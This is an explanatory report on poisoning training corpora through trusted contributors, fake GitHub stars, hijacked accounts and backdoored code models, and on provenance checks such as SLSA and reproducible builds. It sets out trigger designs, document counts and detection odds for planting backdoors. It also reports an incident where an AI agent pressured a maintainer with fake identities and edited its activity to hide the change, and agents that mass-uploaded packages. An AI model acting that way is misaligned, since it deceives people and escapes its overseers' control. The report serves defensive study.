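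Extra paths raise the inclusion probability. If they were independent, with chances p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one copy gets through would be:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

With three paths at 30 percent each, for example, this comes to about 66 percent. Real paths are not fully independent, because a paper that nobody reads will do badly on most of them. Nobody seems to have measured these figures for preprints the way Graf and colleagues did for web comments.

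Withdrawing a paper does little about copies that already exist. When an author withdraws a paper from arXiv, a notice becomes the newest version and the earlier versions stay available. This preserves the scientific record, but a crawler can still collect the old text. A corpus can also contain a retracted journal paper without its retraction. The notice about the Cureus paper, for example, is a separate document with its own identifier.

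Filtering out retracted papers also depends on timing. The crawler behind Olmo's PDFs ran until December 2024, a few weeks after the Cureus paper came out and more than a year before its retraction. Whether it collected the paper is unknown, but a developer who filtered out retracted work at that point would have had no reason to remove it. After Nature's report, several chatbots began to describe bixonimania as fake. Newer crawls will pick up the news coverage along with any surviving copies of the claim, but corpora copied in 2025 have only the claim.

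## What does a trusted account on a code host expose?

arXiv asks many newcomers for an endorsement before they can post. GitHub has no such step, so anyone who opens an account can publish a repository (a project's files with the record of changes to them) within minutes. Someone who only wants code in a training corpus doesn't need anyone's trust. Trust matters more to someone who wants to alter a project that other people already use.

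### How a repository enters a code corpus

The Stack is a widely used family of code datasets from BigCode, an open research collaboration. *The Stack* (2022) describes the first version, more than 3 terabytes of source code. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), the second version has about 900 billion tokens in over 600 languages. Most of it comes from Software Heritage, an archive of public source code. BigCode added pull requests (proposed changes to a project), issues (bug reports and other requests) and notebooks from GitHub. Stack-Edu, the source of Olmo 3's code, is a filtered subset of the second version.

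For the first version, BigCode accepted only repositories whose licences let others redistribute the code. Repository owners choose the licence, so an unknown account can meet this rule as easily as a famous one.

A minimum star count depends on reputation, but OLMo 2's threshold of two stars is so low that an author and one friend could meet it. Quality scores usually depend on the text. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), for example, reproduces a prompt for using a language model to rate answers from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, on a ten-point scale. The author's standing isn't part of the prompt, and a clear, well-commented example with a security flaw could score well.

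Removing duplicates makes bulk copying less useful, because a file pasted into a thousand repositories may count only once. Reputation can matter if a model developer has to choose between near-identical versions of a file. Keeping the version from the repository with the most stars would discard an altered copy in an obscure project, but would also favour an alteration made inside the popular project.

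Inclusion also depends on which version of the dataset a developer uses. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) lists a full version of The Stack v2 with more than 3 billion files, a version without near-duplicates, and two further filtered versions, one covering over 600 languages and the other only 17. A file in a rare language could be in the 600-language version but not the 17-language one, regardless of who wrote it.

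Most public projects accept issues from anyone with an account, so strangers can put text beside a well-known project. Documentation usually sits in the same repository as the code, and a maintainer has to approve a stranger's change to it. None of this establishes that the code is safe. In 2022, BigCode's developers still listed the removal of malicious code as future work. The second version of BigCode's dataset lets developers have their own code removed, which helps with consent but doesn't protect against an owner who planted malicious code.

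One person could supply enough text for the simplest attack. An average code file in the *Olmo 3* pretraining mix has about 800 tokens, calculated from the paper's token and document shares. The 250 documents that made models produce gibberish contained as much text as about 500 such files, which is a medium-sized project. The text that taught an agent to run a harmful command would fill about 125,000 files. A trusted maintainer could not add that many to an existing project unnoticed, so an attacker who needed them would do better to create many new repositories.

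Being trusted in an existing project matters more for attacking its users than for poisoning training data. Jia Tan needed that trust to get a backdoored version of xz onto other people's computers. A necessary part of the backdoor was only in the release archives, so a corpus copied from the public repository would have missed it.

### Bought stars

GitHub stars are also for sale. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub's activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. In one, an account starred a single repository and did almost nothing else. In the other, a group of at least 50 accounts repeatedly starred the same repositories within 30 days of one another.

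The search found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. He and colleagues then kept only repositories with a sudden surge of suspect stars that made up a good part of their total, to avoid blaming projects that fake accounts had starred only as camouflage. That left 18,617 repositories and 301,000 accounts. In July 2024, the worst month, fake-star campaigns involved 16.7 percent of all repositories that received at least 50 stars.

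Good indirect evidence suggests that most of these findings are right. By January 2025, 90 percent of the suspect repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5 percent of a random sample. The method also found 81 percent of the repositories in a known malware campaign. But it ignores repositories with fewer than 50 suspect stars, so it cannot measure how often someone fakes the two stars that OLMo 2 required.

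Most of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that they were probably spreading malware. About 84 percent of all the suspect repositories were active for less than ten days. A corpus builder could therefore remove many of them by checking which repositories still exist some months after copying them. Software Heritage aims to preserve code, so a builder working from its archive would have to make this check separately.

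Bought stars attracted real users for less than two months and then became a liability. Only 78 of the repositories with bought stars reached GitHub's list of trending projects. Most of the accounts that gave the stars did almost nothing else, but about 15 percent also published code and looked more realistic, and He and colleagues could not tell whether some of these belonged to real people.

### Borrowed names and farmed reputations

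A project can also exploit another developer's reputation. *Weaponizing the Commons* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, April 2026) draws on earlier studies and reports to sort abuse on GitHub into eight types, including fake stars and spoofed contributors. A repository's owner spoofs a contributor by listing a well-known developer as co-author of a change. GitHub lets owners do this by adding an email address to the description of the change, and it doesn't notify the person named.

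Reputation farming is closer to infiltration, because it builds up an activity record through trivial contributions, such as approving pull requests that a project has already merged or closed. The profile then shows months of participation, although the account has helped nobody. Other users falsely claim on their profiles to belong to a famous organisation, or present another person's statistics as their own.

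*How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware* (Orchid, 2026) describes a similar trick. Orchid, a developer, searched for one of their own projects and found a copy under another account. The copy included every recorded change and listed Orchid as a contributor. The copier had added only a download link to the readme file, and removed and re-added it every few hours so that the project always looked freshly updated. Orchid then wrote a script that found about 10,000 repositories with the same pattern. GitHub took about six weeks to remove the first ones Orchid reported.

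Cheng and colleagues also built a detector for all eight types of abuse and tested it on 310 repositories and 82 accounts that had been labelled by hand. Its F1 score, which combines the share of abuse caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was above 89 percent for every type.

Those scores would not carry over to GitHub as a whole, because the test set had similar numbers of abusive and normal examples. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of abusive accounts and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest ones. If one account in a hundred is abusive, then among 10,000 accounts it would flag 90 abusive and 990 honest ones, so about eleven of every twelve flagged accounts would be honest. Cheng and colleagues don't estimate how common any type of abuse is, and name large-scale scanning as the next step.

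The detector would also find little in a patient infiltrator's record. It identifies reputation farming from activity on already closed issues and pull requests, whereas Jia Tan's early patches were real work.

### PolinRider rewrote old commits

An account's genuine record can also mislead if someone else gets into the account. PolinRider is a malware campaign linked to North Korea that steals passwords and cryptocurrency from software developers. Some victims ran the malware as part of a coding test for a fake job. *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026), an article in The Hacker News, reports that the attackers use infected computers to push malicious changes to any repository the victim can alter.

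The attackers also hide when they made the changes. According to ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026), the malware rewrites the developer's existing commits, keeping the author, message and date. It then force-pushes the result, replacing the history on GitHub with the altered version. A visitor might see last week's code in a commit dated two years ago and attributed to a familiar developer.

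The campaign grew quickly in 2026. The table combines counts by OpenSourceMalware (2026), which tracks malicious open-source code, with a later count by the security company Apiiro that ThreatRoundup cites.

| Date | Repositories | Accounts | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | 675 | 352 | OpenSourceMalware |
| April | 1,951 | 1,047 | OpenSourceMalware |
| July | 4,367 | 2,152 | OpenSourceMalware |
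| November | at least 7,609 | 2,330 | Apiiro |

More than a quarter of the November total, 2,040 repositories, dates from the eleven days between 27 October and 6 November. The two counters may have used different methods, so the slow growth in accounts after July could be misleading. OpenSourceMalware believed its July figure was too low. It also found that most victims were individual developers using personal accounts.

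Other attackers have used the same disguise. *ForceMemo* (Sharma, 2026) describes a separate campaign that began in March 2026 and put identical malware into hundreds of Python repositories, again keeping the original message and author date. In January, developers of Plone, a system for managing websites, reported that someone had apparently taken over a contributor's account and pushed malicious changes to five repositories (Openwall, 2026). One change reached a project's main branch with a false date of 18 December. The developers noticed the attack because GitHub automatically marks force-pushes on pull requests, and they said they had no reason to distrust the contributor.

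Force-pushing is weak evidence of an attack, since programmers also rewrite history to tidy up their work. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, a study of 111 million repositories in the Software Heritage archive, notes that such rewriting can be legitimate but also gives attackers a chance to slip in malicious code. Few visitors keep an older copy, but anyone who does can detect the rewriting, because each commit's identifier is calculated from its contents and changes when the commit is rewritten.

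PolinRider's operators were after developers' money and passwords, and there is no sign that they wanted to influence a model. Any effect on one would probably be small. If a corpus kept one infected file from each of the 7,609 repositories, it would have about three times the 2,500 documents that had almost no effect in Hu and colleagues' experiment, and far fewer than the half-million that worked. Removing duplicates would reduce the number further. The security company SafeDep found one 58-line piece of the malware in 375 repositories, and a corpus builder might keep only one copy.

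The campaign shows that a commit's author and date are poor evidence of who wrote the code and when. A corpus builder who kept only code dated before 2025 could still collect malware added in November 2026. An outsider would find it much harder to change the date on which the builder or an archive copied the file.

Even without malware, the author's name on a commit proves little. According to GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026), whoever uploads a change supplies the text in its author and committer fields. Since October 2026, GitHub has recorded which logged-in account pushed each commit, and projects can block a push when the committer's email address doesn't belong to that account. This helps against a low-ranking contributor who commits under a senior colleague's name. It would not expose PolinRider, because the malware uses the victim's own access,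 so GitHub would record the victim as having pushed the change. Signed commits have a similar weakness if an attacker controls the computer that holds the signing key.

Another campaign involved more stolen accounts. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that the attackers used 4,837 compromised accounts to open pull requests across 61,764 repositories.

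### Poisoned code models

In 2021, before chatbots became popular, Schuster and colleagues showed that planted files could make code-completion tools suggest weaker encryption. Later work concentrated on hiding the planted material. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes triggers from 2022 made of "dead code", which never runs or changes nothing. It also covers two attacks from 2024, including TrojanPuzzle, that hid insecure examples in docstrings, the explanatory notes that programmers write inside code. A computer ignores docstrings when it runs a program, so a check that only examines working code would miss these examples, but a language model trained on the whole file would still learn from them.

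*Poison with Style* (2026) tested an even less conspicuous trigger, the way a programmer formats code. The researchers fine-tuned coding models on data containing vulnerable examples, then asked the models to complete programs with and without the trigger formatting. In one test, the vulnerability was a failure to check input, such as accepting a negative number as someone's age. The model produced vulnerable code 90.9 percent of the time with the trigger and 5.8 percent without it. The original model's rate was 3.4 percent, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen little change.

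The attack was weaker for SQL injection, a flaw that lets someone run database commands by typing them into a form meant for ordinary text. In one set of tests, the share of vulnerable code rose from 10.4 to 67.2 percent. The researchers suggest that safety training made the underlying model, Qwen2.5-Coder, more resistant but did not prevent the attack.

Hu and colleagues had left open whether planted text could teach a model to add flaws that suit the program it is writing. *Poison with Style* shows that fine-tuning can do this for some common flaws. Its trigger, like Hu and colleagues' more successful one, can occur in a user's normal work without the attacker being present. But fine-tuning uses a small dataset that the developer chooses, while a file on GitHub is diluted among trillions of other tokens. The result does not show how many public repositories an attacker would need.

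An attacker may be able to poison a model without using a code host, through the ratings that users give its answers, which developers can use in post-training. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack that used such ratings to favour code that connects to a website without checking that the site is genuine. When the poisoned model had to choose between a secure and an insecure version, it chose the insecure one 53 percent of the time, while its score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 70 percent. Its choices were close to chance, so the attack removed much of the model's preference for secure code without giving it a strong preference for insecure code. That could still do harm in a tool that writes code for millions of people.

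### Why insecure code is hard to judge

The same line of code can be right in one program and dangerous in another, so readers often have no reference for identifying insecure code, as they would have a history book for checking a claim about a medieval battle. Programmers often turn off the check on a website's identity when they test software on their own computers, but doing so in an app that connects to a bank is a serious mistake. Someone looking at a single file may not know which kind of program it belongs to.

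Insecure code also usually works. In the *LLM Hypnosis* experiment, both versions did what the user asked, so either would have passed a test of whether the program fetched the right data. Honest programmers make the same mistakes, as the recheck of the University of Minnesota's Linux patches showed.

Tests and scanners still catch many flaws. A scanner, which searches code for known dangerous patterns, can find a switched-off identity check with little more than a text search. It can often detect SQL injection by tracing user input through the program to the database. Tests can catch missing input checks by trying absurd values, such as an age of minus five.

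The flaws hardest to detect are omissions. Suppose a shop's website shows an order to anyone who enters its number. Every line of the code may be correct, but the programmer left out the check that the order belongs to the customer. A general scanner isn't programmed with the shop's rules, and a test would reveal the problem only if someone thought to request another customer's order.

Scanning a whole corpus also has drawbacks. Many files won't run on their own, so tests are of limited use, and deleting every file that a scanner flags would remove code written in good faith, as well as lessons that show a flaw to explain it. Checking the code a model writes for a particular program is easier, because the programmer knows what the program should do. This check can also catch a flaw without anyone having to work out whether it came from an infiltrator or from honest programmers' bad habits.

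## Would patience pay off for an attacker?

Jia Tan spent 28 months getting into a position to add a backdoor to xz, and then needed only one bad release. An editor who spent as long earning trust on Wikipedia could add text that others rarely question, but the text would affect a model only if the model learned from enough of it. The xz attack is therefore an uncertain guide to whether the same patience would work against a language model.

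### How far the comparison with software holds

| | Software | Training text | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | One accepted change | Hundreds of documents or more | Defenders |
| Feedback | Minutes to days | Months later, if at all | Defenders |
| Hiding places | Files that nobody reads | Mostly text on a public page | Defenders |
| Side effects | May slow or crash a program | None until a model learns it | Attackers |
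| Repair | Install a clean version | May require retraining | Attackers |

The amount of text an attacker must plant matters most. A computer carries out whatever instructions a program gives it, but each text changes a model only slightly. In experiments, planting the simplest behaviour took about 250 documents, and planting a harmful action took about half a million. Every extra passage gives someone another chance to object. The main benefit of trust is that reviewers may accept an odd change from a respected colleague, but this helps less when hundreds of odd changes form a pattern.

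A software intruder can test a backdoor privately before releasing it and correct it afterwards, as Jia Tan did when xz began to cause memory errors. Someone planting text doesn't know which developers will copy the page, what their filters will remove or how often the remaining text will appear in training. Graf and colleagues call this kind of influence "indirect and probabilistic". Testing the text on a small open model would help only a little, because experiments have given conflicting results about how the effects change as models grow.

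Jia Tan could also hide the backdoor in files that nobody read. An attacker can't hide a Wikipedia passage this way, because the words that enter the corpus are mostly the ones readers see.

People discovered the xz attack because of slow logins and the event-stream attack because of a stray warning. Planted text causes no such side effects, which helps the attacker by making lucky discoveries much less likely.

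Repair is harder too. Linux users could remove the xz backdoor by going back to an older version, but deleting a passage from Wikipedia doesn't change a model that has already learned it. Graf and colleagues warn that fixing the model may require retraining it from scratch. Further training on clean text may weaken a backdoor only slowly, and a replacement model trained on the same Wikipedia snapshot would learn the passage again.

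The attacker's two advantages apply only once enough of their text has reached a model, and the defenders' three advantages make that harder. Earning trust helps an attacker get past scrutiny but does little to help them supply enough text.

### The odds of going unnoticed

Suppose that each planted passage has a 1 percent chance of exposing its author, independently of the others. The chance that *n* passages all go unnoticed is then:

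P(no exposure) = 0.99^n

An infiltrator who plants 250 passages has about an 8 percent chance of escaping detection, and half of all infiltrators would be caught by their 69th passage. These figures assume that each passage has a 1 percent chance of being detected. The chance of escaping depends heavily on that assumption, as this table shows.

| Risk per passage | 50 passages | 250 passages | 2,500 passages |
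|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 78% | 8% |
| 1% | 61% | 8% | Almost 0 |
| 5% | 8% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

For half a million passages to have an even chance of escaping, the risk would have to be about one in 720,000 for each.

Zhemao was exposed after writing some 200 articles of invented Russian history, which suggests a rough detection risk of about 0.5 percent per article. At that rate, 250 passages would have a 29 percent chance of all going undetected. The true average risk is probably higher, because Zhemao became famous for lasting so long, and editors caught after a few false articles don't make the news. Her text was also harder to spot than gibberish would be, because it read like ordinary history.

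An attacker may also need more than 250 passages. The Olmo team used only about 70 percent of the Wikipedia text it had, so getting 250 passages into training would take about 360 on the site, and the chance of escaping would fall to 3 percent. If the amount of text matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 700 articles of average length, and the chance of escaping would be below 0.1 percent.

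The weakest assumption is that each passage's risk of being caught is independent of the others'. Whether a false passage is caught depends largely on whether an expert ever reads it, and that tends to be the same for all of an author's passages. Suppose nine in ten infiltrators write about subjects hardly anyone checks and face a risk of 0.1 percent per passage, while the tenth attracts an expert reader and faces a risk of 9.1 percent. The average risk is still 1 percent, but the chance that all 250 of an infiltrator's passages escape detection rises from 8 to 70 percent.

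Linked detections can also hurt the attacker. When one contribution is exposed, people check the rest, as volunteers did with Zhemao's articles and kernel developers did with the University of Minnesota's patches. Some patterns, like that of the Woodard articles, are visible only across many contributions.

Using several accounts doesn't change the 8 percent chance that all 250 passages escape, but it limits the damage from a single discovery. If ten unconnected accounts each planted 25 passages, each account would have a 78 percent chance of escaping, so about eight would survive on average. But each would need its own history of useful work, and the benefit disappears if someone connects them, as one editor did with the Woodard accounts. Finding links between accounts can therefore help a project more than catching individual passages.

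Exposure also protects a corpus only if it comes before someone copies the site. Multilingual BERT, for example, came out two years before editors banned the leader of the Croatian group. Passages in an existing snapshot stay there whatever happens later, so an infiltrator doesn't have to stay hidden forever. This favours the attacker, but a partial success may be worth little. Under the 1 percent assumption, an attacker has a 37 percent chance of planting even 100 passages without exposure, and 100 documents were too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

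Planting anonymous comments takes far more attempts but much less care. By Graf and colleagues' estimate, getting 250 into a corpus would take about 190,000 attempts (250 ÷ 0.0013). Since most pages have no comments, only about 6,300 comments would have to go online, roughly 18 times the 360 passages needed on Wikipedia. The filters did little to single out planted text, keeping 7.2 percent of pages with their original comments and 5.5 percent of pages with planted ones.

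An infiltrator who loses an account may lose years of work, while a commenter loses almost nothing. Automated comments look like the better choice for an attacker who only wants quantity. Infiltration has an advantage when the text must be longer than a typical comment or must appear in a source that developers barely filter.

### Does AI make patience cheap?

If each infiltrator has an 8 percent chance of complete success, an organisation would need about twelve working independently to expect one to succeed. Employing twelve people for perhaps two years each would be very expensive. AI agents could make the project much cheaper, because they can write many of the patches, articles and replies that earn a contributor trust.

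Propagandists have already saved labour this way. *Generative propaganda* found that a state-affiliated website with ties to Russia produced more disinformation, on a wider range of subjects, after it adopted AI tools. In a survey experiment, readers found its AI-assisted articles as persuasive as the earlier ones. But the site published its own material, so it didn't have to convince any editor or maintainer.

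In July 2026 an AI agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The agent was working on a cybersecurity challenge set by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off, and described the incident in its *Incident Report* in August 2026.

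The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to solve the challenge, and in some runs a faulty prompt led it to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI could not establish how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) examined the role of alignment failures, meaning the model's failure to act as intended and respect its limits.

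The incident lasted at most four days, from 25 to 28 July. In that time the agent, with no person writing its messages, attempted something like the pressure that Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens had put on xz's maintainer over three months. But it had no long record of useful work, so the test shows little about whether an agent could earn trust patiently. However, an agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so an identity created in one session could outlast that session.

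OpenAI's agents instead acted in bulk, uploading more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May to RubyGems, a registry for the Ruby programming language, according to *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026). At the time, SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* attributed the uploads to bot accounts. The registry closed new sign-ups for about four days. *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI later confirmed its agents had used the platform to reach the internet and retrieve public information. The agents had not earned anyone's trust, and there is no sign that they were trying to influence a model.

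AI therefore makes both patience and bulk posting easier, and it is not obvious which it helps more. It can't shorten the time an account takes to age. But sites often respond to bulk activity by restricting newcomers, as RubyGems and arXiv did, which makes established accounts more valuable. If more sites do this, patience could become more worthwhile than it is now.

### Has anyone done it?

The nearest known candidate is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European language model whose developers removed the network's sites from its training data. The paper reports that the French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024 and that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes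 a report by the American Sunlight Project, which warned that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, a practice the group called "LLM grooming". That aim is inferred from how the sites operate, and the network relies on publishing in volume rather than on earning trust.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objecting that NewsGuard had not released all its questions, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had included in its count answers that identified a claim as disinformation.

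In their own test, Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 English questions, four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim, and two-thirds of those came from Gemini. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers, or 8 percent, but just four of these used the site to support the false claim. Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions that matched Pravda stories and covered subjects rarely reported elsewhere. The researchers concluded that the cause was "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and not successful grooming.

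The criticism of the 33 percent figure is convincing, but the two explanations could both be true. A network that publishes on a subject nobody else covers would produce the same pattern, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create data voids deliberately. Thirteen questions asked on one day also can't show how often ordinary users see such claims.

Later studies confirm that the results depend largely on which questions are asked. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Each model repeated contested or false claims in about 70 percent of its 128 answers, though many of those answers included a caveat. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20 percent of all its answers, and Mistral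 did so in 34 percent.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) found almost no role for the Pravda network in 18,263 answers collected from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.0 percent for answers in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of those citations, and openly Russian state media and institutions accounted for most of the rest. The citations did not increase before the election, which suggests that how the assistants chose sources mattered more than a coordinated campaign. They were also most common on well-documented subjects, so data voids cannot explain them all.

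None of these studies isolates the effect of training. The assistants could search the web, and some claims GDI tested were only weeks old, so the models almost certainly found those by searching. A Pravda article that turns up in a search affects one answer, and it stops turning up once the search engine drops it. Its use in an answer doesn't show that the network's 3.6 million articles changed what any model had learned.

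The Pravda network comes closest to infiltration on Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, 79 percent of them in the Russian and Ukrainian editions. According to the online journal Ridl, VIGINUM documented that someone had inserted links systematically. DFRLab found similar biographies with such links in several languages and took this as a sign of coordination.

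Honest editing could explain many of the links. Most of them lead to the network's oldest site, which covers Crimea and looks like a local news outlet. In the Ukrainian edition, the pages with these links include accounts of Russian military losses, an unlikely subject for pro-Kremlin infiltrators to promote. Volunteers also translate articles between editions and copy the references. DFRLab doesn't establish who added the links, why, or whether those editors had earned any standing.

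The amount of text is small in any case. A link doesn't copy the linked article into a Wikipedia snapshot, so only the editor's own words can reach the corpus that way. If every link supported one 30-token sentence, the total would be about 57,000 tokens, spread across hundreds of unrelated subjects. That is roughly a ninth of the smallest dose that Graf and colleagues gave their largest model.

States can also influence models more easily by publishing openly. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, a widely used collection of web pages for training. State media made up 17.8 percent of the Uyghur web data. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) use six studies to show that government control of the media already affects models through their training data. For instance, commercial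 models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. The paper also reports that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is a correlation, and the languages also differ in other ways.

The attackers best able to pay for years of infiltration may need it least. This could change if more developers follow *TildeOpen LLM* and remove propaganda sites from their data. A developer can easily block a known site, but few would block Wikipedia, so a claim that a trusted editor had placed there would still get into the data.

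None of the investigations, incident reports and studies described above documents a confirmed case of contributor infiltration aimed at a training corpus. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because planted text is rarely easy to recognize and most commercial developers don't publish their corpora for others to search. If someone did catch an infiltrator slanting articles, the case might look like any other long-running abuse of Wikipedia, because nobody could tell from the text alone whether its author was writing for human readers or for a model.

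## Can provenance records and signatures catch a trusted insider?

Software developers can record where a file came from and detect whether anyone has changed it since. These records work well against impostors and tampering, but much less well against infiltrators, who use valid accounts and whose work is recorded accurately. The records are mainly useful after someone exposes an infiltrator, when a good record can help a developer find everything the account contributed.

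### Hashes, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, always gives 64 characters. The hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who has the correct hash can detect even a tiny change in the file.

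A hash doesn't show who made a file, so the maker can add a digital signature using a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. An attestation is a signed statement about a file, for instance that a particular service built it from a particular version of the source code.

A transparency log is a public list of signatures or hashes that nobody can quietly alter. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) recommends logging every open-source release. If a thief signs a false release with a maintainer's stolen key, the maintainer can then spot it in the log.

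Sigstore lets developers sign software with temporary keys tied to a known identity, so they have no long-lived key to lose. According to Sigstore's *Tooling* page, a service called Fulcio issues temporary certificates and a log called Rekor records the signing.

in-toto covers the whole path from source code to release. CNCF's *in-toto security self-assessment* explains that a project's owners write a layout listing the steps, who may carry out each one, and how the files from one step feed into the next. The people or programs responsible then sign a record of their step. CNCF (2025), a foundation that supports open infrastructure software, gave in-toto its highest maturity rating in April 2025.

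SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades provenance evidence by how much it proves. Its original scale covers how software is built, and SLSA added one for source code in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025).

| Level | Requirement | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A record of the build process | Catches mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| Build 2 | A hosted service creates and signs the record | Exposes changes made after the build |
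| Build 3 | The service isolates builds and keeps its signing key out of their reach | Protects against tampering during the build |
| Source 1 | A version control system | Identifies the exact version of the code |
| Source 2 | A complete history of who changed what, and when | Traces each change to an account |
| Source 3 | The code host continuously enforces the project's rules | Shows that the rules applied to each change |
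| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to each change | Stops one insider acting alone |

From Source Level 2, SLSA requires the host to block the force-pushing that PolinRider used to disguise malware as old commits. But SLSA does not cover producers who release malicious software on purpose. It can only reduce the risk from insiders within an organisation the user already trusts.

### Malicious packages with valid records

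In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious releases across 42 packages from TanStack, a JavaScript project. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that they first planted code in storage that TanStack's release process shared with less trusted jobs. When the release process ran, the code stole that process's temporary credential and used it to publish the releases. The releases' provenance attestations named the correct repository and release process because the attackers' code ran inside that process.

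npm's built-in records meet only Build Level 2, although several reports said the packages had reached Level 3. A Level 3 service would have kept the jobs separate and blocked this route. TanStack's tests also failed during both runs that published malicious packages. An alert for packages published by a failed run could have exposed the attack within minutes, whereas checking the signatures would have found nothing wrong.

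In June, attackers used a Red Hat employee's compromised GitHub account to add malicious code without review. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, reports that at least 32 packages were then released with valid SLSA provenance. Better isolation between builds would probably not have helped, because the malicious code was already in the repository. A rule that accepted only code approved by two people might have stopped the attack.

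These attackers had to steal their access. An infiltrator would have received it from the project, so there would be no theft to detect.

### Checking xz against its source

Malka (2025) points out in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that Jia Tan built and signed the malicious xz releases. Anyone who checked the signature would have found it valid, and the releases did come from an xz maintainer.

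Comparing the release with the source code was more likely to catch the backdoor, because the build script that activated it was only in the release. But *Timeline of the xz open source attack* notes that packaging a release also adds many legitimate scripts, so an extra one wasn't suspicious in itself, and a check that flagged every extra file would raise alarms constantly. The maintainer of curl, a widely used download tool, considers such differences useful because they let a release include ready-made manuals and set-up scripts.

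Reproducible builds allow a more selective check. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it under the same conditions gets an identical result. Malka, a developer of the Linux distribution NixOS, proposed building xz once from the maintainer's release and once from the archive that GitHub generates from the repository. Extra manuals don't affect the finished library, so the two versions should match unless something has altered the program.

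When Malka tried this comparison on a backdoored release, the two libraries matched at first because the backdoor targeted Debian and Fedora and stayed inactive when NixOS built the package. After Malka imitated the conditions that triggered the backdoor, the library from the maintainer's release was 258 kilobytes and the other was 210. The method therefore works only when the test conditions activate the backdoor, and Malka already knew those conditions.

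Lins and colleagues note that repeating a build from the same compromised archive would reproduce the backdoor exactly. They examined about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on. Only 10 used the archive generated automatically from the repository, and the researchers could not identify the exact source for another 9. The rest used archives that developers had uploaded separately or distributed elsewhere. Arch Linux switched its xz package to the repository on 28 March 2024, the day before the backdoor was publicly disclosed.

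If Jia Tan had also put the build script in the repository, the release and the source would have matched. Other people would have had a chance to notice the script, and Source Level 4 would have required a second trusted person to approve it. At xz that person was Lasse Collin, who already had limited capacity to work on the project. Collin would also have had to approve the test files that contained most of the backdoor. SLSA's *Source* requirements oblige the code host to show reviewers readable changes to plain text, but only recommend this for other files.

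Checks like these help in a case like xz, where the release differed from its source. A false sentence on Wikipedia would be the same in the article, the snapshot and the corpus, so comparing them would not reveal it. An attestation can establish who made something and whether it has changed, but not whether it is true or safe. A signed record of Zhemao's article on an imaginary silver mine would have correctly shown that her account wrote it and that nobody had altered it since.

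### Web addresses that change hands

Hashes do solve a problem with datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content. Many image datasets work this way because copies would take up a lot of space or raise privacy and copyright problems. Each user downloads the images, sometimes years after the list came out. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one can put different images at the listed addresses.

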